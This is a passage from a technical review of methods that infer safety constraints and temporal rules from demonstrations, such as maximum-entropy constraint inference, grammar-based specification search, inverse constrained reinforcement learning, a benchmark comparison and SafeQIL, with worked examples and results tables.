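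A coarse model was good enough for ranking. Increasing the number of cells from 100 to 400 helped, but Stocking and colleagues found little further benefit from finer grids, even though these reproduced the pendulum's motion more accurately. The time step mattered more on the coarsest grid. With a step of 0.2 seconds, the pendulum often couldn't leave its cell before the step ended, so the model treated it as stuck.

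Another simulation used a pendulum that can change length, a simple model of a person standing up from a chair. With 2,500 cells and five demonstrations, the two highest-ranked regions closely matched the true one, and the calculation took about five minutes on one processor core. This model has only four dimensions. Ten divisions along each of ten dimensions would produce ten billion cells, so the approach can't model a whole body in much detail.

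In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2022) avoid dividing the states into cells. They train a neural network by reinforcement learning to earn reward while keeping its choices as varied as the maximum-entropy model requires. They then run the learned policy many times and use the share of runs that enter each candidate region to estimate m, the probability that banning that region would remove.

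Sampling error is small. With 10,000 runs, an estimate of m has less than a 0.07 per cent chance of being off by more than two percentage points. This figure doesn't cover errors in the learned policy, which may be larger. Many policy networks choose actions from a single bell curve, so the policy tends to pass an obstacle on one side when the model requires some runs on each side. The researchers therefore gave the network a short list of actions and let it assign any probability to each. When the demonstrators are highly skilled, nearly all simulated runs follow the best route, and few show what a driver would do if something blocked it. For such cases, the researchers propose sampling from a less careful driver and reweighting the runs.

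On the pendulum, the new method did about as well as the grid when the forbidden region lay near a stable position, and better when it lay where the pendulum is unstable and small errors grow. The method can also do most of its computation before anyone gives a demonstration. It ranks the regions in advance, then crosses out those the demonstrator enters and picks the highest-ranked one left.

The researchers tried this with a person driving a one-tenth-scale car by remote control around an obstacle in the right-hand lane. They had tuned the reward and β to match how the person drove when not avoiding an obstacle. The program chose among 28 regions of road after each of seven drives. It picked the region closest to the obstacle three times and a neighbouring region four times.

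Stocking and colleagues explain that in those four drives the person turned slightly earlier than necessary, and the program treated this safety margin as part of the obstacle. Combining the drives would probably have corrected the error. The ranking was the same for all seven, so the three drives that led to the closest region had apparently crossed the neighbouring one and ruled it out. If the person had left the same margin every time, no drive would have crossed the neighbouring region, and combining them would not have helped.

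## Choosing one temporal rule from 930 candidates

The bans in the last two sections apply regardless of what the demonstrator did earlier. Other safety rules concern the order of events, such as "disconnect the power before opening the case". A *temporal rule*, which papers often call a specification, is a yes-or-no condition on a whole trajectory and may depend on the order of events. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017; published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018) adapts the maximum-entropy method to choose among such rules.

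The example is a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. It is already programmed to reach a yellow tile, where it can recharge, without touching red tiles, which are lava. It lacks a second rule: after stepping on a blue tile (water), it must dry off on a brown tile before it recharges. The observer has to infer this rule from five demonstrations given by a human operator.

### Why the rule needs memory

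The robot may step onto a charger next to it only if the robot is dry. The tile and the action are the same whether the robot is wet or dry, so no reward or ban attached to tiles and actions can express the rule. The model needs two extra bits of memory, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has already recharged while wet.

A designer who knew the rule could add these bits to the state, but an observer still trying to infer the rule doesn't know which events to record. Recording everything soon becomes impractical. With four possible moves per step, there are over a million ten-step sequences.

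Even for the part of the task that needs no memory, a learned reward failed when the grid changed. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the water and drying tiles and used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward for recharging and avoiding lava. With a discount factor of 0.69, a robot maximising this reward behaved correctly. The researchers then removed one charging tile, in the top-left corner, and kept the same reward. On the new grid, the path with the highest discounted reward went through the lava.

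For example, suppose a charger gives a reward of 10, a lava tile gives a penalty of 2, and each step multiplies later rewards and penalties by 0.69. A charger three safe steps away is worth 10 × 0.69³ = 3.29. Without that charger, the robot can reach another in eight safe steps, for 0.51, or in three steps with lava on the second, for 10 × 0.69³ − 2 × 0.69² = 2.33. The lava route is worth more, so the penalty keeps the robot off lava only when a safe charger is nearby.

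Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that a different discount factor would fix their example, but someone would have to notice the problem and choose one. Temporal rules avoid this trade-off and are easier to combine than rewards. Two rules joined with "and" must both hold, while adding two learned rewards requires deciding how much each should count.

### Scoring a rule against random actions

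The model gives a trajectory a reward of λ if it obeys the candidate rule and 0 if it does not. Its probability is

P(ξ) = w(ξ) exp(λφ(ξ)) / Z,

where φ(ξ) is 1 for a trajectory that obeys the rule and 0 for any other, and w(ξ) is the probability of the chance events along the way. If λ is zero, this describes a robot that picks its actions at random.

Let q be the probability that random actions obey the rule, and p the share of demonstrations that obey it. The factor exp(λ) is the same for every trajectory that complies, so the model can only scale the compliant trajectories up and the others down. To match the demonstrations, the compliant ones must have a total probability of p instead of q. If P₀(ξ) is the probability of a trajectory under random actions, this gives

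P(ξ) = P₀(ξ) × p/q if ξ obeys the rule,

P(ξ) = P₀(ξ) × (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not.

P₀ is the same for every candidate and drops out of the comparison. Of N demonstrations, pN obey the rule, so the log-likelihood compared with random actions is

N × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The bracketed term is the KL divergence between the demonstrated compliance rate and the random one. On its own, it would give a rule and its negation the same score. The researchers therefore set the score to zero whenever the demonstrators comply less often than random actions would.

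If every demonstration complies, the score is N ln(1/q). The table shows what this means for five demonstrations.

| Random actions obey the rule | Score if all five comply | Score if four of five comply |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10% of the time | 11.5 | 6.8 |
| 1% of the time | 23.0 | 15.9 |

The search for forbidden cells discards a rule if one demonstration breaks it, but this method doesn't. A strict rule that one demonstrator broke can therefore score higher than a looser rule that everyone obeyed, as in the table (15.9 versus 11.5).

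With perfect compliance, the score has the same form as Scobee and Sastry's −ln(1 − m), because 1 − m is also a probability of complying by chance. However, they calculate that probability for someone already pursuing the known goal, not for someone acting at random. Suppose random actions reach a charger without touching lava 10 per cent of the time, and do so while also avoiding a far corner 5 per cent of the time. Adding a ban on the corner raises the score by 5 ln 2 = 3.5, although a robot heading for the charger would have no reason to go there.

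A better baseline would be behaviour that lacks only the rule in question. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), which infers rules about how people arrange objects, uses demonstrations made without the rule to estimate how often an arrangement would satisfy it unintentionally. This requires extra data, much as Scobee and Sastry needed recordings of people crossing an empty floor.

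### From a grammar to a list

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wrote a grammar that generates candidate temporal rules. Gradient ascent can't find the best rule, because there is no small step from "dry off before recharging" to "dry off after recharging". The grammar has three temporal operators: H ("at every step so far"), P ("at least once so far") and S ("since").

The simplest expressions are the four colours and their negations, which makes eight. Adding pairs of these joined by "and" or "since" brings the total to 136. The next level allows any of the 136 alone or two of them in an "if … then" statement, which makes 18,632. Putting H or P in front of each doubles this to 37,264. Many of these formulas are contradictory or mean the same as another, and the researchers report 930 candidates after removing those that could never be true. Each candidate also includes the known requirement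 to recharge and avoid lava.

Scoring a candidate requires p and q. Finding p is easy, because a program only has to check five demonstrations. Finding q means counting all the random trajectories that obey the rule, which took 0.4 seconds on average. The researchers therefore wanted to calculate q for as few candidates as possible.

They did this by using implications between rules. Any trajectory that avoids both lava and water also avoids lava, so random actions can't obey the stricter rule more often than the looser one. If the same number of demonstrations obey both, the stricter rule scores at least as high, and the program can skip the looser one. (The printed lemma about how the score changes with q has its inequality reversed, but the proof and the algorithm are right.)

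The program starts with the impossible rule, which no trajectory obeys, and works towards looser rules. It calculates q only when a candidate accepts more demonstrations than every rule directly below it in the ordering. If "avoid lava and water" accepts three demonstrations and "avoid lava" accepts all five, both may need a score, because the looser rule accepts two more demonstrations but has a higher q.

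The search took about 95 seconds and calculated q for 172 candidates, about 18 per cent of the list. The researchers put the saving over brute force at about 5.5-fold. The rule with the highest score was

H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown)).

In words, whenever the robot is on a charger and has ever been in water, it has not been in water since it last stood on a drying tile. This is the missing rule. The printed grammar can't produce "P blue" inside a condition, but it can produce H(yellow ⇒ (¬blue S brown)), which means the same if "since" also holds for a robot that has never touched water.

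That is an impressive result from five demonstrations, but it depended heavily on which rules were on the list. As with forbidden cells, a stricter rule such as "follow one of these five routes exactly" would have scored higher if the list had included it. The experiment also covered only one grid and one hidden rule.

The time saved was modest too. Scoring all 930 candidates at 0.4 seconds each would have taken about six minutes, compared with the reported 95 seconds. That figure also appears to leave out the time a logic solver spent beforehand comparing the candidates to find the implications. The researchers point out that these implications don't depend on the layout of the grid, so the same list can be reused for many grids.

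Comparing every pair takes about 432,000 comparisons for 930 candidates, but trillions for a few million. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, estimated that trillions of comparisons would take weeks or months. They instead searched by making random changes to *reward machines*, small diagrams that track past events and assign rewards based on them. Their likelihood uses the Boltzmann-rational model, not maximum entropy.

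On the recharging grid, a robot trained on the inferred reward earned an average of 1.0 per episode, the same as the demonstrator. However, the program needed 1,000 demonstrated episodes and was given the number of memory states in the true machine.

### Demonstrators who slip

The 2018 model wrongly treats chance events as if the demonstrator could partly choose them, as does the 2008 taxi formula for random outcomes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia replaced the 2018 model with the causal model.

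The rule may depend on anything that happened earlier, so the soft Bellman backup assigns a value to each *history* (everything that has happened so far) instead of each tile. The only reward comes at the end, and it is θ if the history obeys the rule and 0 if it does not. A higher θ makes the model more likely to obey the rule, so the program can find the θ that matches the demonstrated compliance rate by *bisection*, which repeatedly tries the midpoint of an interval and keeps the half that contains the answer.

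The number of histories is the main difficulty. With four actions and two possible outcomes for each, there are over a billion ten-step histories. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid listing them by using a *binary decision diagram*, a compressed form of the tree of histories.

The diagram merges branches with identical futures, such as two routes that bring a dry robot to the same tile at the same time. It also removes choices that can't affect the result. For example, once a robot has touched lava, it has broken the rule whatever it does next. The backup must still count the removed choices, so with four actions it adds ln 4 to the value for each removed choice. The diagram grows at most linearly with the number of steps if a fixed number of memory states is enough to check the rule.

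The experiment used an eight-by-eight grid where each move had a one-in-32 chance of slipping to the left, and six demonstrations of at most ten steps each. One demonstration failed because the demonstrator kept slipping and couldn't dry off in time, but it was not labeled as a failure. The table compares the likelihood of the demonstrations under seven combinations of rules with their likelihood under random actions.

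| Candidate rule | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The complete rule ranked first despite the failed demonstration. The demonstrations were roughly 160,000 times as probable under it as under the runner-up, which omits the lava. The diagrams for these seven candidates had between 523 and 1,913 nodes, and each took one to two seconds to build. However, the researchers chose the candidates by hand, so the experiment tested the scoring but not the search.

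The negative numbers mean that part of a correct rule can fit worse than no rule. Someone whose only aim was to avoid lava would have no reason to walk to a charger and would probably stay well away from the lava. The score in the 2018 paper can never be negative, so a search that adds one requirement at a time needs more care with the causal model, where it could reject "avoid lava" before finding the rest of the task.

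In another test, the only demonstration was a failed attempt to reach a charger while avoiding lava. Under the causal model, the attempt was more than three times as likely given the true rule as given the alternatives, including random actions. The older model ranked the true rule last by a small margin.

The older score did so badly because it ignores how hard the demonstrator tried to follow the rule. If the assumed compliance rate is 90 per cent, the model multiplies the probability of every failed trajectory by 0.1/(1 − q), where q is the probability that random actions satisfy the rule. When q is below 0.9, this factor is less than 1, so any failure counts against the rule. The causal model scores each choice, so repeated attempts to return to the right path still count as evidence for the rule.

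### Proposing rules from unexpected choices

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia left open which rules to score. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS; Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) proposes new candidates by looking at where the current one predicts the demonstrations badly. Its candidates are *finite automata*, diagrams with a fixed number of memory states. In the robot example, the states might be "dry", "wet", "recharged" and "failed", and stepping on a blue tile would move the automaton from "dry" to "wet". An automaton can have any finite number of states, so there are infinitely many possible automata.

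Suppose the current candidate is "avoid lava and recharge", and a demonstrator slips into the water, then detours to a drying tile. The detour has a low probability under this candidate because going straight to the charger would have been quicker. DISS labels the direct route as a failure and searches for a small automaton that rejects it, such as one that requires drying off.

The program uses a gradient to find useful routes to relabel, even though the automata have none. At each point in a demonstration, it computes the value of leaving the demonstrated path there. The *surprise* of a demonstration is the negative logarithm of its probability, and it changes smoothly with these values. If the demonstrator has a 0.6 probability of leaving at a certain choice under the model, raising the value of leaving by a small amount raises the surprise of that choice by 0.6 times that amount. To reduce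 the surprise, the program should lower the value of leaving, so it picks a route that leaves there and succeeds under the current rule, then labels it a failure. When the value of leaving should be higher, for instance because that would make a risky action look safer, the program labels a failed route a success.

The search tries to minimise each candidate's score, which is the size of its automaton plus the surprise of the demonstrations. The size term favours simple rules, and the surprise still comes from the maximum causal entropy model. The program uses *simulated annealing*, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate so that it doesn't get stuck, and does so less often as the search continues. Every ten iterations, the program also returns to one of the best candidates found so far.

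In the first experiment, the program started with one incomplete demonstration and the information that the task involved recharging and avoiding lava. It found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. In the second, it started with two complete demonstrations and no information about the task. It improved greatly at iteration 15, when it found that touching lava means permanent failure. Both searches found the drying rule.

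The relative savings in time were smaller than those in iterations. The first experiment took 353 seconds, compared with 820 for a method that tried automata in order of size. The second took 542 seconds, compared with 617. All the methods worked on a simplified problem that ignored white tiles and treated consecutive tiles of the same colour as one.

The learned automata differed from the true one, partly in what should happen after events that, on this grid and within 15 steps, left the robot no chance to do anything else that mattered. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that demonstrations in general have this limit. For example, behaviour on a grid without lava cannot show that lava is forbidden.

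Some of the missing information could come from a description in words. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) combines DISS with a language model that answers "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether a sequence of tiles is acceptable. In the paper's example, the description mentions lava and recharging but leaves out drying, which the demonstrations imply. Neither the description nor the demonstrations alone consistently identified the correct automaton. Allowing "unsure" improved the results, because the language model otherwise tended to invent an answer when the description didn't cover the case.

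### Searching without a likelihood

Other methods search for logical formulas without calculating how probable the demonstrations are. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) treats the problem as a game between a program that proposes rules and a robot that earns as much reward as it can while obeying them. The program uses a genetic algorithm that represents each formula as a tree and creates new formulas by swapping branches between trees or by changing, adding or removing parts. It also adjusts numerical thresholds, such as how close the robot may come to a red area.

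A candidate's fitness is the share of the robot's past trajectories that it forbids, minus a penalty for long formulas. If the candidate forbids any demonstration, the share counts as zero. This is close to Scobee and Sastry's idea of removing the most alternatives without excluding a demonstration, but it uses a count of trajectories instead of a maximum-entropy likelihood. After each round, the robot learns a new policy under the proposed rule, and the trajectories from that policy become new alternatives for the next rule to exclude.

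In one task, the true rule was to stay more than 0.2 units from red areas at all times and more than 0.25 from blue ones until reaching a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the program inferred a formula with almost the same meaning and thresholds of 0.205 and 0.267. Trajectories that obeyed this formula broke the true rule 1.3 per cent of the time. For a rule about visiting three areas in order, the violation rate was 18.5 per cent.

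When the researchers trained robots under the learned rules, violations were more common. In a simulated test of inserting a peg into holes at unfamiliar angles, 63.3 per cent of attempts broke the true rule, usually only slightly. In a separate check on a formula learned for the same task, only 11.2 per cent of the trajectories that obeyed the formula broke the true rule. Many of the violations therefore seem to have happened because the robot didn't follow the learned rule. Cho and colleagues explain that their training method turns the rule into a penalty, which lets the robot accept some violations in exchange for reward.

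Recorded trajectories can also contain errors, for example when a sensor fails. The method in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) starts with sequences labelled as good or bad behaviour. For each sequence, it generates every version that differs from the original in at most a chosen number of true-or-false readings. With two readings at each of two moments, allowing one error gives five versions, including the original. A solver then looks for the shortest formula that correctly classifies at least one version of each sequence, apart from a permitted share of exceptions. This method doesn't use a maximum-entropy likelihood either, and unlike the others it needs examples of bad behaviour.

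The results were mixed. In a test on air conditioning, the true rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four cases, the program inferred that the air conditioning may be on only when the room is occupied. An air conditioner that never runs would satisfy the inferred rule but break the true one whenever an occupied room got hot. Fahim and colleagues report recovering part of the temporal structure in five of six further tests, but no learned formula matched the true one exactly, and two contained no temporal operator. The formulas were still mostly closer to the true ones than those from an existing method that assumes accurate recordings.

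A long list of candidate rules is less of a problem if the observer can ask questions. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, generated up to 5.1 million formulas and kept those that agreed with ten labelled trajectories. Their program then repeatedly chose two of the remaining formulas, found a trajectory that one allowed and the other forbade, and asked a teacher whether it was acceptable. Each answer eliminated every formula that disagreed with it.

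When the program compared all the remaining candidates, it identified all 36 target rules. It needed an average of 6.2 further questions if any sequence of events was possible and 2.5 if the environment ruled some out. The method needs no model of how people choose, because the teacher judges the trajectories directly. But the teacher was a simulation that always labelled trajectories correctly. One wrong answer from a person could eliminate the true rule, and the program has no way to restore it.

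## Constraints represented by penalties and neural networks

Listing candidate rules becomes impractical when a rule concerns continuous quantities, such as how far a robot may lean at each speed. The constraint can instead be described by a set of numbers, which gradient ascent adjusts together in small steps. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, use one number, a penalty, for each state, action and feature. They tested the method on Scobee and Sastry's grid, where it had to learn 92 penalties, one for each possible single ban.

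The program keeps the nominal reward R_N fixed and subtracts the penalties from it:

R_C = R_N − ω · φ.

Here φ records the cell, action and colour involved in a move, and ω lists the penalties. The gradient is the expected features minus the observed features, which is the taxi model's gradient with its sign reversed. A penalty therefore rises as long as its feature is more frequent under the model than in the demonstrations.

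Suppose again that only three walks are possible across the floor with the dark patch. If the demonstrators cut straight across the patch in one demonstration in ten, the learned penalty is 1.17 per step, the value at which the model also crosses it one time in ten. A search for hard bans would have to drop the patch from its list after the first crossing.

To compare penalties with bans, Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty into a score between 0 and 1:

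score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(penalty − σ) / σ)),

where σ combines the standard deviations of the nominal and learned rewards. They interpret the score as the probability that something is forbidden. But a penalty of zero gets a score of 0.27, so it is safer to treat the score as a rescaled penalty.

On Scobee and Sastry's grid, anything with a score of at least 0.6 counted as forbidden. Gradient ascent made fewer false bans than the greedy search when there were few demonstrations, and about as many when there were more. On random grids with soft constraints, the program rarely added constraints that weren't there, but it underestimated roughly 8 to 10 per cent of the real ones.

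Every real penalty in these experiments took 50 off the reward, and a straight step took off 4. Avoiding one penalised cell was therefore worth up to 12 extra steps, so on a small grid the penalty was almost a ban. The experiments don't show whether the method can distinguish a mild penalty from a severe one. Some of the grids also had actions that failed 10 per cent of the time. For these, Glazier and colleagues give the approximate likelihood from the 2008 taxi paper, which can lead the method to infer a rule from ordinary caution.

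### A network that outputs permissions

A separate penalty for each cell is no use for a robot whose joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the table of penalties with a neural network. Given a state and an action, the network outputs a number ζ(s,a) between 0 and 1, the probability that the action is allowed there. The permission of a whole trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product of the permissions of its steps, so a single forbidden step brings it close to zero. The probability of a trajectory is

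P(τ) = exp(βr(τ)) ζ(τ) / Z.

If every permission is 0 or 1, this is Scobee and Sastry's model, in which the sum excludes forbidden trajectories. Values in between act as penalties. With β = 1, a permission of 0.5 affects a trajectory's probability as much as subtracting 0.69 from its reward, and a permission of 0.01 as much as subtracting 4.6.

The gradient of the log-likelihood again compares two averages:

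∇L = E[∇ log ζ(τ)] over demonstrations − E[∇ log ζ(τ)] over the policy's trajectories.

Each update raises the permission for what the demonstrators did and lowers it for what the policy did. These changes cancel where both do the same things equally often. A place that neither visits contributes nothing to the gradient, so its permission depends on how the network generalises from other places.

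Training alternates between two loops. The inner loop trains a policy to maximize reward under the current constraint while keeping its choices as random as the maximum-entropy model requires. The average of 1 − ζ(τ) must stay below a small budget α. The budget can't be zero because the network's outputs never quite reach 1, and a trajectory of 1,000 steps, each with a permission of 0.999, has a permission ζ(τ) of only 0.37. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, enforces the budget by setting how heavily violations are penalized. It rises when the policy exceeds the budget and falls when the policy is below it.

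The outer loop then updates the network. In the floor example, the first policy crosses the patch, so the outer loop lowers the patch's permission. The next policy goes around the patch along the top or bottom row. If the demonstrators used only the top row, the bottom row's permission falls too, and gradient ascent produces the same overly broad ban as the greedy search.

Training a new policy after every change to the network would take too long, so Anwar and colleagues reuse trajectories from an older policy. They correct for the difference with *importance sampling*, which reweights samples from one distribution to stand in for samples from another. The task reward is the same under the old and new constraints, so it cancels, and the weight of each step is the new permission divided by the old one. A step whose permission has fallen from 0.8 to 0.4 counts half as much. The derivation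 assumes that the partition function has barely changed, which becomes less accurate as the network moves away from the old constraint. The program therefore estimates the KL divergence between the old and new policies in both directions and trains a new policy when either estimate exceeds a limit. In tests on one simulated robot, both the weights and the limit were important.

To keep the network from forbidding everything the demonstrators didn't do, Anwar and colleagues add a *regulariser*, a term that discourages extreme solutions:

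−δ Σ |1 − ζ(τ)|,

where the sum covers both the demonstrations and the policy's trajectories. A ban now has to raise the likelihood by more than it costs. The constant δ does the same job as Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold, and someone has to choose it too.

The first test was a small track that a vehicle should drive round clockwise, earning 3 points each time it moves onto a golden tile. An ordinary learner learns to earn more by moving on and off one golden tile. The other tests used two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, which move backwards more easily than forwards. A hidden rule stopped them from moving more than 3 units backwards.

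In all these tests, policies trained with the learned constraint did about as well as the demonstrators. A simpler baseline, which did equally well, trains a classifier to tell demonstrated behaviour from the policy's behaviour and adds the logarithm of the classifier's output to the reward, with no budget or multiplier. Their results differed only when the researchers applied the constraints learned from Ant to other robots. Under the baseline's constraint, the new robots broke no rules but earned less reward than a robot that ignored the rules, so its constraint evidently forbade too much.

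Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is valid only when each action has only one possible outcome, and that they consider only hard constraints. The method also needs a simulator in which the policy can break the rule many times before the network has learned it.

### Five robots and a highway

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) proposed a common set of tasks for testing such methods, which researchers had previously tested on tasks they designed themselves. The set has five simulated robots with limits on their position and a highway simulation with a limit on either speed (40 metres per second) or distance to other cars (20 metres).

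Liu and colleagues compared four methods. MECL is Anwar and colleagues' maximum-entropy method, and GACL is the simpler baseline that adds a logarithm to the reward. BC2L combines a similar classifier with constrained policy training. VICRL, which Liu and colleagues introduced, learns a probability distribution over each permission instead of a single value. The policy must satisfy constraints sampled from these distributions, which makes it more cautious where the demonstrations leave the permission uncertain.

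The table shows the percentage of test runs in which the trained policy broke the hidden rule.

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Highway, speed | 14 | 33 | 31 | 24 |
| Highway, distance | 19 | 33 | 41 | 31 |

None of the methods was reliable. Averaged over the seven tasks, the violation rate was 23 per cent for VICRL, 25 for GACL, 36 for BC2L and 42 for MECL. GACL had low violation rates on the highway, but its rewards there were also low, at −19.3 and −17.0, compared with 1.0 and 2.2 for MECL. It also failed every time on the pendulum, where the reward is highest on the forbidden side.

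The highway simulation replays traffic recorded on German roads, but the demonstrations come from a simulated driver that Liu and colleagues trained to obey the two limits. Nobody knows exactly which rules the recorded drivers were following, so rules inferred from their driving couldn't have been checked. The results therefore don't show whether these methods can infer the rules of human drivers.

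In further tests, Liu and colleagues added random actions to make some demonstrators break the rule. MECL coped best, though it too did much worse once 80 per cent of the demonstrations contained a violation. GACL and BC2L were the most vulnerable. Small random disturbances to the robots' movements did little harm and sometimes reduced violations, but larger ones made the results worse.

### Penalties for random outcomes

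Other drivers are unpredictable, so the highway calls for a model that allows for chance. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use causal entropy, which McPherson and colleagues had used for ranking bans on a grid. They look for a policy that earns a high reward and has a high causal entropy, while matching the demonstrators' average features. The Lagrange multipliers for this matching condition, λ, become penalties, which the soft Bellman backup subtracts from the reward:

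Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ · φ(s,a) + γE[V(s′)],

where γ is the discount factor. The learned cost of an action is therefore λ · φ(s,a). The program updates the penalties much as Glazier and colleagues do, but never lets one fall below zero. V is still the soft maximum, except that β now stands for the weight on entropy, so a higher β means more random choices, the reverse of the rationality parameter.

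Baert and colleagues mean to allow a small mismatch α between the two averages, but their printed formula has the wrong sign for α, so a larger α would raise the penalties instead of relaxing them. The error doesn't affect their experiments, where α is zero.

The method provably converges when a table can hold all the states and actions. For fixed penalties, repeated policy updates approach the best policy. The remaining problem is convex in the penalties, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. If the penalties change slowly enough relative to the policy, the whole procedure converges. The proof assumes fixed features, but in the version for robots a neural network also learns the features. Even in the small case, the inferred cost function explains the demonstrators' average feature values but need not be the true rule.

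The benefit of causal entropy was clearest on a grid where actions sometimes sent the walker to a random neighbouring cell. As these random moves became more frequent, violations rose only slightly under Baert and colleagues' method but more sharply under MECL and VICRL, which use ordinary entropy. GACL had the highest reward and the most frequent violations. On the highway, Baert and colleagues' method beat the other three by a wide margin. No method could avoid violations entirely, because some scenarios start with the car already breaking the limit.

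Baert and colleagues' method also did well on the five robots. It earned more reward with fewer violations than the other methods on the half-cheetah, walker and pendulum, and matched them on the ant. On the swimmer it had the fewest violations, but GACL earned more reward. Causal entropy can't explain these gains, because each of the robots' actions has only one outcome, which makes causal and ordinary entropy the same. Part of the improvement probably came from training the feature network beforehand to compress and reconstruct recorded behaviour. Without this step, the swimmer broke the rule on 22 per cent of time steps.

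The choice of β mattered even more. The swimmer broke the rule on 33 per cent of time steps with β at 0.00001, 0.2 per cent at 0.0001, and 12 per cent at 0.001. Baert and colleagues recommend tuning β for each environment. That is easy in a benchmark, where researchers know the true rule and can count violations, but an observer trying to discover the rule can't tune β this way.

They also repeated the test that applies a constraint learned from Ant to two other robots, a circling point robot and an Ant with two disabled legs. Their constraint worked slightly better than that of Anwar and colleagues, and much better than those from VICRL and GACL.

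### Leaving out the multiplier

Anwar and colleagues' method has three nested searches, for the constraint, for the multiplier that enforces it and for the policy. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues that the search for the multiplier is unnecessary. The policy maximises r − λc, where r is the reward, λ is the multiplier and c is the learned cost, so only the product λc affects the policy. A cost of 1 with a multiplier of 5 has the same effect as a cost of 5 with a multiplier of 1.

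They prove that the multiplier is redundant whenever the set of possible costs is a *convex cone*, which here means that multiplying any cost in the set by a non-negative number gives another cost in it. A network with outputs between 0 and 1 doesn't meet this condition, but one that can output any non-negative number does. When the condition holds, the problem is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known. The theorem doesn't guarantee that either version will find the best cost, or that the best cost is the true rule.

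Hugessen and colleagues point out that earlier studies had used simple inverse reinforcement learning as a baseline without trying to adapt it to constraints. They suggest several changes:

- The network's output is unrestricted above zero and heavily damped below it, and a regulariser keeps the cost of demonstrated actions close to zero. Unlike Anwar and colleagues' regulariser, it leaves the cost of all other actions alone.
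- The program estimates future reward and future cost separately, because the task reward stays the same during training while the learned cost keeps changing.
- The program periodically resets the last layer of its networks, so that habits the policy formed before it had a useful constraint don't persist.

Hugessen and colleagues report that the simpler method did as well as or better than the constrained ones on simulated robot tasks. The 2022 benchmark also supports this, since GACL has no multiplier and averaged 25 per cent violations against MECL's 42. However, GACL's rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, and it did badly on Baert and colleagues' random grid. GACL also lacks Hugessen and colleagues' changes, so its failures are weak evidence against their version.

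The multiplier may still be useful after training. If a new task offers larger rewards, a program can raise the multiplier until violations are back within the budget, which it can't do with a fixed penalty.

### A safer policy without a rule

People who only want a robot to behave safely may not need to know the rule. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros present SafeQIL, which learns how valuable each action is and never produces a constraint. A classifier estimates the probability p(s) that a state comes from the demonstrations. The reward for a step is then, in effect,

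p(s) r(s,a) + (1 − p(s)) log p(s).

In familiar states this is close to the task reward. In a state with p = 0.1, the robot gets a tenth of the task reward, minus 2.07. An action that leads back to familiar states therefore has a higher value than one that leads further away. Papadopoulos and Vouros see this as an advantage over multiplying permissions along a trajectory, where one bad step ruins the whole trajectory, so the robot gains nothing by recovering.

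SafeQIL also puts a soft cap on the value of actions in unfamiliar states. The cap is the estimated value of what the demonstrator did in the most similar recorded state. If the cap is 10 and the current estimate is 13, the program pushes the estimate down, but it leaves an estimate of 8 alone. This keeps the robot from entering unknown territory because of an overoptimistic guess. (The printed formula selects the recorded state with the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one.)

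Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated robot tasks with hazards from Safety-Gymnasium. For each task, they recorded 40 demonstrations by people steering with a keyboard, none of which incurred any safety cost. The table gives the average safety cost per episode, with the reward in brackets. For Anwar and colleagues' method, it gives the results for whichever of two settings had the lower cost.

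| Task | SafeQIL | Anwar and colleagues | VICRL | Imitation only | No constraint | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 34.2 (5.3) | 42.8 (−0.5) | 63.0 (21.9) | 44.8 (7.2) | 49.2 (27.5) | 0 (11.4) |
| Circle within a boundary | 29.3 (27.1) | 34.1 (8.2) | 5.5 (26.3) | 34.0 (11.9) | 392.2 (58.8) | 0 (24.3) |
| Press a button | 70.1 (−3.8) | 145.9 (−15.8) | 34.7 (−14.1) | 98.2 (0.1) | 299.3 (19.5) | 0 (14.1) |
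| Push an object | 57.2 (−0.6) | 178.8 (1.2) | 55.8 (−9.1) | 88.0 (0.8) | 245.4 (1.5) | 0 (7.5) |

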